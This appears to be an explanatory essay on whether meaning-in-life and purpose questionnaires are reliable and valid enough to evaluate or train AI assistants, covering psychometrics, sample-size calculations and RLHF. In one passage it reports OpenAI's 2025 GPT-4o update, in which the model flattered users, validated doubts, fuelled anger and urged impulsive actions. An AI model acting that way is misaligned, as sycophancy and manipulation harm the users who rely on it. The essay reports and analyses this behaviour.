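# Can an AI system's effects on meaning and purpose be measured well enough to be engineering targets?

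## The objection and what it is about

In psychology, meaning in life is a person's sense that their life is comprehensible, has a direction and is worth living. Psychologists have measured it with questionnaires since the 1960s. Some AI researchers now want to use such measurements to compare AI systems, decide which ones to release, or even train them. Critics object that meaning and purpose are too subjective, and measurements of them too noisy, for any of these uses.

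Suppose a company has two versions of a chat assistant, A and B, and wants to know which leaves users with a stronger sense of purpose after three months. It randomly assigns each volunteer one version and gives everyone the same short questionnaire at the end. On a scale from 1 to 7, users of A average 5.0 and users of B average 5.1.

Psychologists call purpose in life a construct because nobody can observe it directly and researchers must infer it from answers or behaviour. The company wants to know the assistant's purpose-relevant effect, rather than how much purpose users have. This effect is the change in a person's meaning or purpose that the assistant causes, compared with what would have happened with the other version or with no assistant. A user who finds a good job in week six may well report more purpose in week twelve, but that is evidence about the assistant only if the assistant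 helped the user get the job. Random assignment helps because such luck should be about equally common in both groups.

Whether the gap of 0.1 means anything depends on the reliability and validity of the scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. It is low if people whose lives have not changed tick a 4 on Monday and a 6 on Thursday. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the scores as a measure of purpose for a given use. A questionnaire that gave each person nearly the same score every week but mostly measured cheerfulness would be reliable but not valid for this company's use.

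If the company releases B because of its higher average, the score is an evaluation target, meaning a score used to judge, compare or approve systems. If engineers train the next version to raise the score, it becomes an optimisation target. A company that tries two hundred variants, each time keeping the one with the highest purpose score, is also optimising, though more slowly.

OpenAI ran a roughly similar comparison in April 2025, using other measures. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gave a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT assistant, to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between responses shown side by side, and their usage. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the user results and launched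 the update. Within days it began rolling the update back, because the model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. The user test did not measure how those users' lives were going some months later.

OpenAI has published a longer-term standard for its video app. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Sora 2* that most users, looking back over six months, should feel that their life is better than it would have been without the app, and that OpenAI would otherwise change the service or, failing that, close it. This is an evaluation target, but it is hard for users to judge accurately because they have to imagine their life without the app. A randomised trial makes that comparison far better than memory does.

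### What psychologists mean by meaning in life

In their review *The Science of Meaning in Life*, King and Hicks (2021) distinguish the meaning of life, which they leave to philosophers and theologians, from meaning in life, an experience that people have to varying degrees and can report on. We can call this experience "felt meaning" to distinguish it from whether a life really has meaning.

For decades researchers measured the experience without defining it. In the Purpose in Life test of 1964, people completed the words "My personal existence is" by choosing a number from 1 (meaningless, without purpose) to 7 (purposeful, meaningful). In the Meaning in Life Questionnaire of 2006, they rate statements such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose". Its scale for the presence of meaning is now the most widely used measure. King and Hicks concede that it is awkward to name an ambiguous construct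 in the items that measure it, and they head their discussion of measurement with the phrase "whatever that is". Even so, when Gallup asked representative samples in 132 nations whether their life had a special purpose or meaning, on average 91 per cent said yes.

A definition came later. In 2016 Martela and Steger, in *The three meanings of meaning in life*, distinguished three components, and Martela and Steger (2023), in *The role of significance relative to the other dimensions of meaning*, turned them into an eleven-item questionnaire on which people rate each statement from 1 (not at all true) to 7 (very true):

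- Coherence is the sense that one's life is comprehensible. It is the cognitive component, and a typical item is "I can easily make sense of my life".
- Purpose, the motivational component, is the sense of having core goals, aims and a direction. "I pursue one or more big purposes in my life" is one of its items.
- Significance is the sense that life has inherent value and is worth living, an evaluation of one's own life. People rate, for example, "Every day I experience the sense that life is worth living".

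Other psychologists replace significance with mattering, the belief that one's life makes a difference to the world, even on a cosmic scale. Martela and Steger point out that people may think nothing they do will matter in a thousand years and still find their lives significant to themselves. *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* describes the agreement on three components as recent and tentative, which seems fair. The components are also hard to separate in data. In the sample Martela and Steger used to finalize their scale, scores on the three correlated at between 0.73 and 0.79 (where 1 is a perfect correlation), and in later samples some pairs went above 0.85. A three-factor model still fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. A company could therefore ask about purpose in particular, but it would struggle to show that its assistant had changed users'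 sense of purpose without also changing coherence and significance.

Pleasure and meaning are partly distinct. *Searching for meaning is associated with costly prosociality* cites a study by Choi and colleagues, who asked people about their experiences during daily life. Watching television or going to a party went with more happiness and less meaning at that moment, while working or visiting a hospital went with the reverse. But a good mood also raises meaning scores. King and Hicks report experiments in which happy music or newspaper comics raised them. They also describe a five-day diary study in which people's daily good mood was a better predictor of how meaningful they later judged the week to have been than their daily ratings of meaning were. An assistant that is merely pleasant to talk to could therefore raise a purpose score for a while.

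Life satisfaction is a person's verdict on how well their life is going. The OECD's *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025) separate it from meaning by dividing subjective well-being into evaluations of life, feelings at a given time, and eudaimonia, which here covers the perception that what one does is worthwhile and has meaning. The short list of questions that the OECD recommends to every national statistics office includes one on satisfaction and another on whether the things one does are worthwhile. In one of Martela and Steger's samples, with 171 people, the three components of meaning correlated with life satisfaction at between 0.62 and 0.69, so each shared somewhat less than half of its variance with it. In an OECD working paper, *Measuring eudaimonic components of subjective well-being*, Abdallah and Mahoney (2024) argue for asking about eudaimonia separately because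 people have goals other than being happy and because eudaimonic feelings predict later outcomes such as health. They acknowledge that researchers have long disagreed about what eudaimonia is. About 90 per cent of OECD countries collect data on life satisfaction, but as of 2023 only six regularly asked the core question on whether life feels worthwhile.

Engagement differs in kind from all of these because it records what people do with a product, such as minutes spent, messages sent and return visits. Somebody may use an assistant every evening because it helps with a project they care about, or because they have nobody else to talk to. And if an assistant persuades a lonely user to join a choir, that user's engagement will fall on choir nights. Engagement is attractive largely because it is easy to count. The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay by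 people who work in AI, contrasts time on a site, a straightforward number, with the felt sense of meaning, which is hard to quantify, especially for a company that sees only how somebody uses one app.

### Training on preferences, and the wish for something longer

Companies now shape their assistants to a large extent with people's judgements of single responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two candidate responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Engineers then usually fit a reward model, a second network that gives each response a number *r*. They fit it so that the probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 comes close to

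1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

If two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to choose either, and if one leads by 2, about 88 per cent of raters would choose it. Finally, the engineers adjust the assistant so that responses with a high *r* become more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly. Developers seldom train on human preference alone. OpenAI says it rewards correctness, safety and conformity with its own behavioural rules, as well as whether users like the response. But the preference part depends on a judgement that somebody makes during the session, and nothing that happens to the user afterwards affects *r*.

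Rating each response on its own hardly matters as a limitation when the task is a summary or a piece of code. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that it matters a great deal when people bring assistants their relationships and hard decisions. Its example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and, on any one evening, not wrong. Repeated over weeks, it can put off an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single responses will not capture that effect. Rewarding the eventual outcome instead is difficult because of what engineers call the credit-assignment problem. When the result arrives after weeks, it is unclear which of several hundred responses contributed to it. Training therefore drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful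 and immediate.

Anderson and colleagues want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode optimised and evaluated for long-term well-being. Providers would follow up with consenting users days or weeks later and use the answers first for evaluation, then for training only where researchers have validated them. Well-being here is broader than meaning and covers less regret, progress towards goals and better relationships. Purpose is one possible outcome among these, and probably not the easiest to measure.

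Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) make a wider proposal in *Positive Alignment*. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has mostly aimed at preventing harm. The group, whose members work at Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, wants a complementary programme that makes human flourishing, including meaning and purpose, "a technical target". They too object that what users prefer can differ from what is good for them, for instance when users prefer flattery to truth or a quick answer to understanding. They note that existing benchmarks of flourishing consist largely of single questions and answers, although the user's state over time is what matters. They concede that data on this are hard to collect at scale, and propose quicker proxies, which are quantities measured in place of the one that matters, such as immediate shifts in a user's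 sense of autonomy or competence. They also warn against treating well-being as a single objective to maximise, so they use "target" loosely.

*Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) argues in economic terms that, because AI scales up whatever objectives people build into it, the lack of a rigorous, scalable measure of flourishing is a "critical vulnerability". A sceptic could cite this as an admission that no such measure exists.

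### The argument and its ambiguous words

The objection, set out as an argument, runs as follows.

1. Scores of meaning and purpose are noisy.
2. They are subjective.
3. An engineering target must be neither noisy nor subjective.
4. So scores of meaning and purpose cannot be engineering targets.

The conclusion follows, provided that "noisy", "subjective" and "target" keep the same sense from one line to the next. Each of them has several.

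"Noisy" can mean that a person's answers vary even though nothing in their life has changed. This is random measurement error, and averaging over many people reduces it. But purpose itself also rises and falls, for example with changes in a job or a marriage, and a score that moves with it is accurate. People who call such scores noisy often mean that an assistant is a small part of most users' lives, so any effect it has is hard to detect among the effects of illnesses, love affairs and redundancies. The Gradient essay raises this difficulty, which would remain even with a perfect questionnaire because it comes from the size of the effect. Finally, if the users who are doing worst stop answering the follow-ups, the averages will be biased in one direction, and recruiting more users who drop out in the same way will not remove the bias.

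In one harmless sense, felt meaning is simply subjective. The psychologist Eric Klinger, whom King and Hicks quote, called meaningfulness "a pervasive quality of a person's inner life". Pain is subjective in this way too, and doctors work to reduce it. "Subjective" can also describe data that come from a person's own report, but self-reports are not always about subjective things. As the OECD notes, people also report their own income. A more troubling possibility is that everybody answers by a private standard, so that a 5 from one person means something different from a 5 from another. Erika, who calls flourishing "deeply personal" in *The measurement problem we can't ignore*, describes a related worry from a workshop at MIT on benchmarks for flourishing, where her team found that the same emotional support might help one person and enable harmful patterns in another. The most damaging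 sense of "subjective" would be that there is no fact for a score to get right or wrong. Somebody may believe this about whether a life truly has meaning and still accept that there are facts about whether the person living it feels that it does.

How accurate a measure must be depends on what "target" means. A company that only wants to notice when its users' sense of purpose is falling can use a crude indicator. Choosing between two versions of an assistant requires a more precise measure, because the difference between them may be small. Training requires a better measure still, because it pushes the assistant towards whatever raises the score, including changes that raise it without improving users' sense of purpose. A score too noisy for training may still be usable for comparing versions once a year.

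Engineers also do not apply the objection's requirement that a target be neither noisy nor subjective. OpenAI trained on thumbs-up ratings, which are subjective and erratic. After the rollback, it committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' qualitative impressions, even when it could not quantify the problem perfectly. OpenAI's own account of the April update points to a fault other than noise or subjectivity, although a defender of the objection will blame the update on such targets. Users in the test apparently did like the new version, so their ratings were not wrong about that. But the ratings were a poor guide to whether the assistant was good for people, and the company had also added them to the training reward. Those are failures of validity and optimisation, two words that do not appear in the argument.

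*Culture in the Code* (2026) contains a more radical objection, which does not depend on measurement noise. In its account, even a precise specification of a value replaces the value itself when it becomes an optimisation target, and many values have a right amount, so pushing them ever higher overshoots. Anybody who accepts this would refuse to train a system on scores for purpose even if the questionnaire were flawless, though they might not object to using it to compare A and B.

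Anderson and colleagues record a narrower version of the objection than the four-line argument, among the alternative views at the end of their paper. According to this version, long-term measurement of well-being is "too noisy and too privacy-sensitive" for use in training. A company that asks users again after some weeks may get few answers, and skewed ones, from which it learns little outside one area of life. Doing this on a large scale would also give it a motive for intrusive data collection. This version applies only to training and replaces the concern about subjectivity with one about privacy.

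They agree that measurement is difficult and must protect privacy by design, but reply that the present alternative is to optimise for plentiful proxies such as engagement and retention. These proxies can also shape people's long-run outcomes, and nobody audits them. They therefore call for minimal, opt-in outcome signals with explicit evaluation protocols.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that refusing to measure well-being leaves assistants without a target, because they will still have one, and it may be worse. But the problems with engagement as a target don't make a purpose score a good one, and companies could start auditing engagement, or stop training on it, without adopting a purpose score. The reply also doesn't address noise, and the safeguards it recommends may well add to it, because fewer people will answer, volunteers may differ from the rest, and a minimal questionnaire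 has fewer items over which errors can average out. To defend the score itself, Anderson and colleagues would need evidence that these volunteers' answers track long-term well-being better than engagement does, and still do so once a company trains on them.

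## Reliability and measurement noise

Psychologists have a standard way of putting a number on how noisy a questionnaire is. Classical test theory treats a person's observed score X as the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that this person would get if they could answer the same questionnaire again and again, in the same circumstances and with no memory of earlier answers. It need not be the truth about their purpose. If the questionnaire mostly measures cheerfulness, so does the true score. The theory assumes that errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with true scores. The variances (the squares of the SDs) then add up, and reliability is the true part of the total:

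var(X) = var(T) + var(E)

reliability = var(T) / var(X)

At a reliability of 0.70, 70 per cent of the variation in users' scores reflects differences in their true scores and 30 per cent is measurement error. Because reliability is a ratio, it depends on who answers as well as on the questionnaire. The same questionnaire will be less reliable among hospice volunteers who nearly all feel a strong sense of purpose than among a cross-section of the public, even if the volunteers' answers contain no more measurement error.

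Researchers can't observe true scores, so they measure the same people twice in some way and check how closely the results agree. If the true scores are the same both times and the errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two measurements equals the reliability. The methods differ in what they repeat, so they detect different errors.

### What each estimate of reliability misses

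Internal consistency compares the items of a questionnaire with one another at a single sitting. The usual coefficient is Cronbach's alpha. For k items that correlate with one another at r on average, it is roughly

alpha = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the meaning in life questionnaire*, gave five items on the presence of meaning to 328 Chinese students four times in a year. In the first round, the average correlation between items was 0.43. The formula gives an alpha of 0.79 for five such items, close to the reported 0.78. One such item would have a reliability of about 0.43, and ten would have a reliability of 0.88, because errors specific to individual items cancel out over many items. But alpha doesn't detect errors that affect all of a student's answers in one sitting. A student who has just heard good news may rate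 all five items higher, and alpha counts the increase as true variance.

Test-retest reliability is the correlation between two sittings, so it counts both passing moods and real changes in people's lives as error. It misses errors that recur, such as a habit of choosing high numbers or a memory of last month's answers. It can also exceed alpha. Şahin and Öner (2026), in *Physical education and sports teacher candidates’ perspectives on meaning in life*, quote alphas of 0.77 and 0.83 for the two scales of the Turkish Meaning in Life Questionnaire, and retest correlations of 0.89 and 0.92 over four weeks. This can happen because somebody who takes "My life has a clear sense of purpose" to be about their career will probably take it that way both times, which counts as error in alpha but as part of the true score in the retest. The Turkish retest correlations are well above those from other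 countries, so a company would be unwise to plan on them.

Researchers can also compare raters. In *The Meaning in Life Questionnaire*, Steger, Frazier and colleagues (2006) asked 70 American students to find at least three friends or relatives who would fill in the questionnaire as they thought the student would. The students' own scores for the presence of meaning correlated with these ratings at 0.28, and at 0.39 when the students answered again a month later. Comparing raters misses errors they share, for instance if the same cheerful manner misleads them all. It also counts any part of a person's felt meaning that friends cannot see as error. A correlation of 0.28 is therefore weak evidence that the students' own answers were noisy.

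### The main questionnaires

The Purpose in Life Test has 20 items rated from 1 to 7, so totals range from 20 to 140. The systematic review *Purpose in Life in Older Adults* gives the conventional cutoffs as above 112 for definite purpose and below 92 for a lack of clear purpose. Wnuk and Marcinkowski (2012), in *Do Existential Variables Mediate Between Religious-Spiritual Facets of Functionality and Psychological Wellbeing*, report that the two halves of the original test correlated at 0.82. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so psychologists adjust this correlation with the Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), which gives 0.90. Wnuk and Marcinkowski also cite retest correlations of 0.64 to 0.70 over six months for the Polish version.

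The Meaning in Life Questionnaire has five items on the presence of meaning and five on the search for it, such as "I am looking for something that makes my life feel meaningful". A company interested in purpose would use the presence scale, since a rise in searching could be good or bad. Besides the one-month retest by Steger and colleagues and the four rounds in Guizhou, two studies followed students for nine months or more. Steger and Kashdan (2007), in *Stability and Specificity of Meaning in Life and Life Satisfaction*, retested 82 American students after about 13 months. Kwok, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and changes in meaning in life profiles*, surveyed students in Hong Kong in September 2019 and June 2020.

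The Life Engagement Test measures purpose by how much people value what they do. One of its six items is "To me, the things I do are all worthwhile". *Patient-reported outcome measures for life engagement in mental health*, a systematic review, gives figures for the test from general, student and clinical samples. The psychologist Carol Ryff's purpose subscale focuses more on goals and the future. On its seven-item form, people score lower if they agree that they take each day as it comes and seldom think ahead. *Sense of Purpose Following a Dementia Diagnostic Appointment* used this form with patients and their care partners.

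| Questionnaire | Alpha | Retest correlation | People retested, or sample | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose in Life Test | 0.88 | 0.86 after 1 month | 70 US students | Steger and colleagues |
| Purpose in Life Test, Polish | 0.91 | 0.64–0.70 after 6 months | Several populations; alpha from 115 students | Wnuk and Marcinkowski |
| Meaning in Life, presence | 0.81, 0.86 | 0.70 after 1 month | 70 US students | Steger and colleagues |
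| Meaning in Life, presence, Turkish | 0.77 | 0.89 after 4 weeks | Turkish adaptation study | Şahin and Öner |
| Meaning in Life, presence, Chinese | 0.78–0.85 | 0.64–0.76 between rounds over 1 year | 328 students in Guizhou | Luo and colleagues |
| Meaning in Life, presence | 0.86, 0.92 | 0.42 after 9 months | 302 Hong Kong students | Kwok and colleagues |
| Meaning in Life, presence | 0.83, 0.88 | 0.41 after 13 months | 82 US students | Steger and Kashdan |
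| Life Engagement Test | 0.72–0.87 | 0.61–0.76 | General, student and clinical samples | *Patient-reported outcome measures for life engagement in mental health* |
| Ryff's purpose subscale, 7 items | 0.75 | – | Dementia patients and care partners | *Sense of Purpose Following a Dementia Diagnostic Appointment* |

Many of these samples are small. With 70 people, a correlation of 0.70 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.56 to 0.80. The Guizhou correlations are also higher than raw scores would give, because they are between latent factors, which a statistical model estimates after removing the measurement error in individual items.

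A single question, such as the OECD's on whether the things one does are worthwhile, has no alpha because there is no second item to compare it with. The items in Guizhou correlated at 0.43 to 0.55 on average, so a reasonable guess for the reliability of one question of this type is about 0.5, though that may be too low. Wnuk and Marcinkowski cite retest correlations of 0.76 over two months and 0.65 over two years for another single question, the Cantril ladder, which asks people to rate their life from 0 to 10, but it measures satisfaction with life rather than meaning.

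### When low stability is real change

The retest correlations of the presence scale fall as the interval grows. Steger and Kashdan cite a correlation of 0.80 over two weeks. It was 0.70 after a month and 0.41 after 13 months. If people's sense of meaning never changed and their errors were independent from one sitting to the next, the correlation would be the same at every interval. The decline suggests that some of the apparent unreliability over a year is real change in people's sense of meaning. If the reliability of one sitting is 0.80, a correlation of 0.41 between observed scores implies a correlation of about 0.51 between true scores, so people's positions relative to one another could have changed considerably.

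This calculation is rough because the three figures come from different samples. The figure for the longest interval is the least certain because it is based on only 82 of the original 359 students, and those 82 answered on paper the first time and by email the second.

In Hong Kong, the alphas were high, at 0.86 and 0.92, but scores correlated at only 0.42 over nine months, or 0.47 after correcting for the errors of single items. Between the two surveys, the city went through mass protests, with police besieging university campuses, and then the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, so students' sense of meaning probably changed. With only two rounds, we can't tell how much of the instability was real and how much came from moods on the day. Three or more rounds would help, because moods should fade from one round to the next while lasting changes persist.

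Day-to-day variation can carry information too. *The unbearable lightness of meaning* (Kashdan and Steger, 2013) reports two daily-experience studies in which people whose sense of meaning fluctuated more also reported less meaning and lower life satisfaction. Purely random errors would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but it could arise because people who always score near the top of the scale have little room to fluctuate.

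Life satisfaction is a useful comparison because many governments already measure it. Among the 70 American students, a five-item life satisfaction scale had a retest correlation of 0.80 over a month, compared with 0.70 for the presence scale and 0.86 for the Purpose in Life Test. Over 13 months, in Steger and Kashdan's sample, life satisfaction and the presence of meaning were about equally unstable, with correlations of 0.40 and 0.41. Momentary mood is less stable, as it should be. Wnuk and Marcinkowski cite retest correlations of 0.39 to 0.71 among students for a common mood scale. Rejecting purpose scores because of their reliability alone would mean rejecting life satisfaction scores too.

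The most reliable questionnaire is not always the best. Having 20 items makes the Purpose in Life Test more reliable, but Steger and colleagues found that it correlated at 0.70 on average with measures of life satisfaction, self-esteem and optimism, compared with 0.44 for the presence scale. Part of what it measures consistently may be general well-being.

### One user's score

A company might want to follow each user's sense of purpose and adapt the assistant when it drops. For this the relevant quantity is the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in one person's score:

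standard error = SD × √(1 − reliability)

At a reliability of 0.70 this is 0.55 SD. A change involves two scores and therefore two errors, so the smallest change that is unlikely to be error alone, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

1.96 × √2 × 0.55 SD ≈ 1.5 SD

The presence scale runs from 1 to 7, and the smallest detectable change in one user's score is 1.7 points, given the SD of about 1.1 points per item that Steger and colleagues found. A user who goes from 5 to 6 has not shown a detectable change.

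*Positive Orientation* (Oleś and Jankowski, 2017) reports an SD of 17.8 points on the Purpose in Life Test among 159 Polish students. With a retest reliability of 0.70, the upper end of the Polish six-month results, the smallest detectable change in one student would be 27 points. But only 20 points separate "no clear purpose" from "definite purpose", so measurement error alone could move a student from one to the other. With the American one-month reliability of 0.86, the smallest detectable change would still be 18 points.

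Quoting alpha instead would make individual scores look more precise than they are, because alpha leaves out differences in mood and circumstances between two sittings, which matter when measuring whether somebody has changed. An alpha of 0.90 would put the smallest detectable change at 0.9 SD, which is too low. To detect a change of half an SD in one person, a company would need a reliability of about 0.97. It could also average about nine questionnaires before the change and nine after it, spaced widely enough for their errors to be independent, but few users would put up with so many.

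If a company flags everyone whose score has fallen by more than 1.5 SD, it will flag about 25,000 of every million users whose sense of meaning has not changed. Meaning questionnaires are too noisy to guide how an assistant treats individual users, except perhaps to prompt a gentle question after a very large fall.

### Comparing groups

Choosing between versions A and B is a different problem, because the company needs only the two averages. If each version has n users, the standard error of the difference between the averages is SD × √(2/n). Assuming an SD of 1.1 points and 200 users of each version, the standard error would be 0.11, about as large as the gap between A's 5.0 and B's 5.1. With 5,000 users of each, it would be 0.02, and the same gap would be hard to explain by chance.

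Before a trial, researchers calculate how many people they need for a given power, the probability of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. For 80 per cent power at the usual 5 per cent level, the number in each arm (the group that gets one version) is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in SDs. To detect a difference of 0.05 SD, the company needs about 6,280 people per arm. This assumes that 0.05 is the difference in units of the observed scores. If the company cares about a difference of 0.05 SD in true scores, measurement error makes it look smaller, and it must divide n by the reliability. At 0.70 that means about 8,970 people per arm. With a single question and a reliability of 0.5, it would be about 12,560.

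A perfectly reliable questionnaire would therefore reduce the sample the company needs by only 30 per cent compared with one whose reliability is 0.70. The remaining noise comes from real differences between users. Some have a strong sense of purpose and others very little, for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and random assignment never spreads them perfectly evenly across groups. In a comparison of groups, these differences add more noise than the questionnaire does, although people who complain about noisy purpose scores usually blame the questionnaire.

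The company can remove part of that variety by asking everyone the same questions before the trial and adjusting for their answers. If scores before and after correlate at r, the required number of people is multiplied by 1 − r², so a correlation of 0.7 reduces 8,970 per arm to about 4,575. That correlation is optimistic for a long trial, because when the reliability is 0.70, it means that nobody's true position has shifted. The correlation was about 0.4 over nine months in Hong Kong and 13 in the United States, and at that level the company needs about 7,500 people per arm. Longer trials are better for studying lasting effects, but they make the baseline less useful.

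Technology researchers have run trials on this scale. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election in the United States. They randomly chose 27 per cent to receive $150 for staying off the platform for six weeks. The others received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so that everybody would feel they were in a deactivation study. Before and after, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed and anxious in the past four weeks, choosing from five options ranging from "never" to "all of the time". An index of the three answers had an alpha of 0.79 in the Facebook sample and 0.78 in the Instagram sample, no better than the questionnaires in the table.

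Staying off Facebook improved the index by 0.060 SD, enough to move the median user to the 52.4th percentile. Staying off Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The differences between the groups as assigned were slightly smaller, at roughly 0.05 and 0.04 SD, because some people in the deactivation groups logged back in. Averaged over both platforms and all three feelings, the effect was too small to notice in an individual. It was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

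The Facebook result was clearly distinguishable from chance, with a p-value below 0.001. The Instagram result was less secure, because its p-value rose from 0.016 to 0.14 when Allcott and colleagues adjusted for all 61 outcomes they had planned to test, most of them political. So about 15,000 people were barely enough to detect an effect of 0.04 SD, even with adjustment for the baseline. They also found an improvement of 0.111 SD among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but they had not planned this analysis, and the evidence that the effect differed between age and gender groups was weak.

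These experiments show that self-reports can reveal small effects of technology despite their noise. They did not measure purpose, though, and leaving Facebook for five extra weeks is a bigger change than getting a slightly different chat assistant. Detecting a difference of 0.02 SD between two versions of an assistant requires about 39,000 people per arm before any adjustment. A company with hundreds of millions of users could find that many people, but an independent researcher probably could not.

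### The reliability paradox

Psychologists designed these questionnaires mainly to tell people apart, which the company does not need to do. Cognitive psychologists had the opposite problem when they used tasks that produce consistent effects to measure differences between people. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word, and they are slower when the word names another colour. This delay is among the most dependable effects in psychology. Yet when Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) assessed the Stroop task and six other classic tasks in *The reliability paradox*, retest reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82 and were low for most tasks. According to the abstract, they were low because people differed little from one another, not because the measurements were especially inaccurate.

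In an invented example, the average delay is 60 milliseconds, people's true delays have an SD of 10, and measurement errors have an SD of 20. The reliability is then 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, which makes the task nearly useless for ranking people. But the average over 50 people has a standard error of only about 3 milliseconds, so an effect of 60 is unmistakable.

Large differences between people raise the reliability of purpose scores but make a product's effect harder to detect. The effect size in a trial is the difference between the groups divided by √(var(T) + var(E)), where var(T) is the true variance between people and var(E) is the error variance, so more true variance makes the effect size smaller. Suppose version B of a product raises scores by 0.05 on two questionnaires, each with an error variance of 0.3. The first has a true variance of 0.7 and a reliability of 0.70, while the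 second has a true variance of only 0.1 and a reliability of 0.25. A trial would need 6,280 people per arm with the first questionnaire and about 2,510 with the second, so a company that chose the one with the higher reliability would pick the wrong measure.

The advantage shrinks once the company adjusts for a baseline, because the baseline predicts the stable differences that get in the way. If the before-and-after correlations equal the reliabilities, the numbers fall to about 3,200 and 2,355. The second questionnaire is also useful only if it responds as strongly as the first, and a scale on which everybody scores about the same may be insensitive. The company would need trials to check this, because a reliability coefficient does not measure sensitivity to change.

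Low reliability coefficients can also result from how researchers compute scores. *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks* examined a battery of such tasks with hierarchical Bayesian models, which estimate the variation within and between people together instead of first averaging each person's responses. Reliability appeared poor with traditional statistics, but with the hierarchical models, retest reliability was good to excellent in almost all tasks and conditions. The reliability of purpose scores will probably improve less, because five answers on a questionnaire provide much less data than hundreds of timed responses.

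### The reliability of averages for versions

When a company tests many versions of an AI system, it can use generalisability theory to estimate how dependable each version's average score is. Classical test theory puts all error into a single term, while generalisability theory splits it by source, such as raters, items and occasions (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025).

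The analyst first chooses the object of measurement, the thing that the scores should tell apart. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on language models that grade language learners, the objects are the learners' responses. The conditions that could have been different are called facets, and there they are the grading prompt, the model and the run. A first study estimates how much variance comes from each source and each combination of sources. The generalisability coefficient is then

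variance between objects / (variance between objects + relative error variance)

Relative error includes only what can change the ranking of versions. If everyone's sense of purpose drops in February, all versions' scores fall equally and the ranking stays the same. Absolute error also includes that drop, which matters if the company requires a version to average at least 5.0.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the theory to benchmarks and makes the AI system the object of measurement, where earlier work on language models had used the test item. For purpose scores, the objects are the versions of the assistant, and differences between users, which counted as true variance when the aim was to rank people, become error. The coefficient is now the system-level reliability. Suppose that the versions' true effects have an SD of 0.03, measured in SDs of users' scores. The average over n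 users has an error variance of 1/n, so

system-level reliability = 0.03² / (0.03² + 1/n)

With the same questionnaire, the reliability of the version averages is 0.31 with 500 users per version and 0.82 with 5,000. A measure too unreliable for judging individual users can therefore rank versions quite well if enough people answer. If too few answer, even a measure that ranks users very well can fail to rank versions.

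The coefficient depends on an estimate of how much versions differ, which is imprecise when there are few versions. A company may have thousands of answers for estimating the error, but five versions give it only four degrees of freedom for estimating the variance between them. *Ask Which, Not How Good* therefore also calculates the minimum detectable difference between two versions, 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance), which does not depend on the variance between versions. It is 0.12 SD with 500 users per version and 0.04 SD with 5,000. This figure is more practical for a company that has only two versions, but a true difference of exactly this size would reach significance only about half the time.

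Surveying more users reduces only the error that comes from users. Suppose some versions do relatively well in some months, perhaps because one is good at helping students through exams, and this interaction between version and month has an SD of 0.02. If the company surveys 5,000 users per version in a single month, the system-level reliability drops from 0.82 to 0.60, and it could not exceed 0.69 even with unlimited users. Spreading the same 5,000 people over four months raises it to 0.75. *Ask Which, Not How Good* describes a similar ceiling for benchmarks scored by language models, and calls running more items "futile" against one component of the error. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out another problem with such scoring, which is that familiar coefficients may describe the set of responses rather than the model judging them.

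### Errors that do not average out

Averaging works because independent errors tend to cancel out. If the company puts its questionnaire inside the chat window, and version B's warmer tone makes people answer more generously, the errors all raise B's score, and adding more users won't remove the bias. Nor will it remove the bias from people guessing what the researchers hope to find. Allcott and colleagues designed their control group partly to reduce this effect, but concede that they cannot definitively rule it out.

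Dropout can bias results when it differs between groups. In the deactivation experiments, 10 per cent of the Facebook participants and 13 per cent of the Instagram participants did not complete the final survey, which is good for a field experiment. But people in the deactivation groups were about two percentage points more likely to complete it. If those extra respondents had scored one SD above the rest of their group, they would have raised its average by about 0.02 SD, which is a third of the Facebook effect and half of the Instagram effect. That is a harsh assumption, and Allcott and colleagues judged from the data that dropout was unlikely to have changed the results much. A company that surveys users of its own app should expect far more dropout, particularly if people who are unhappy with a version stop opening it.

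A huge sample also cannot replace random assignment. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own data, the results were biased in unpredictable directions relative to the experiment's. For the experiment itself, Facebook and Instagram showed invitations to more than 13 million people, and less than one per cent of them completed the study. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among those who joined, but even with statistical weights, the effect may differ for those who ignored the invitation.

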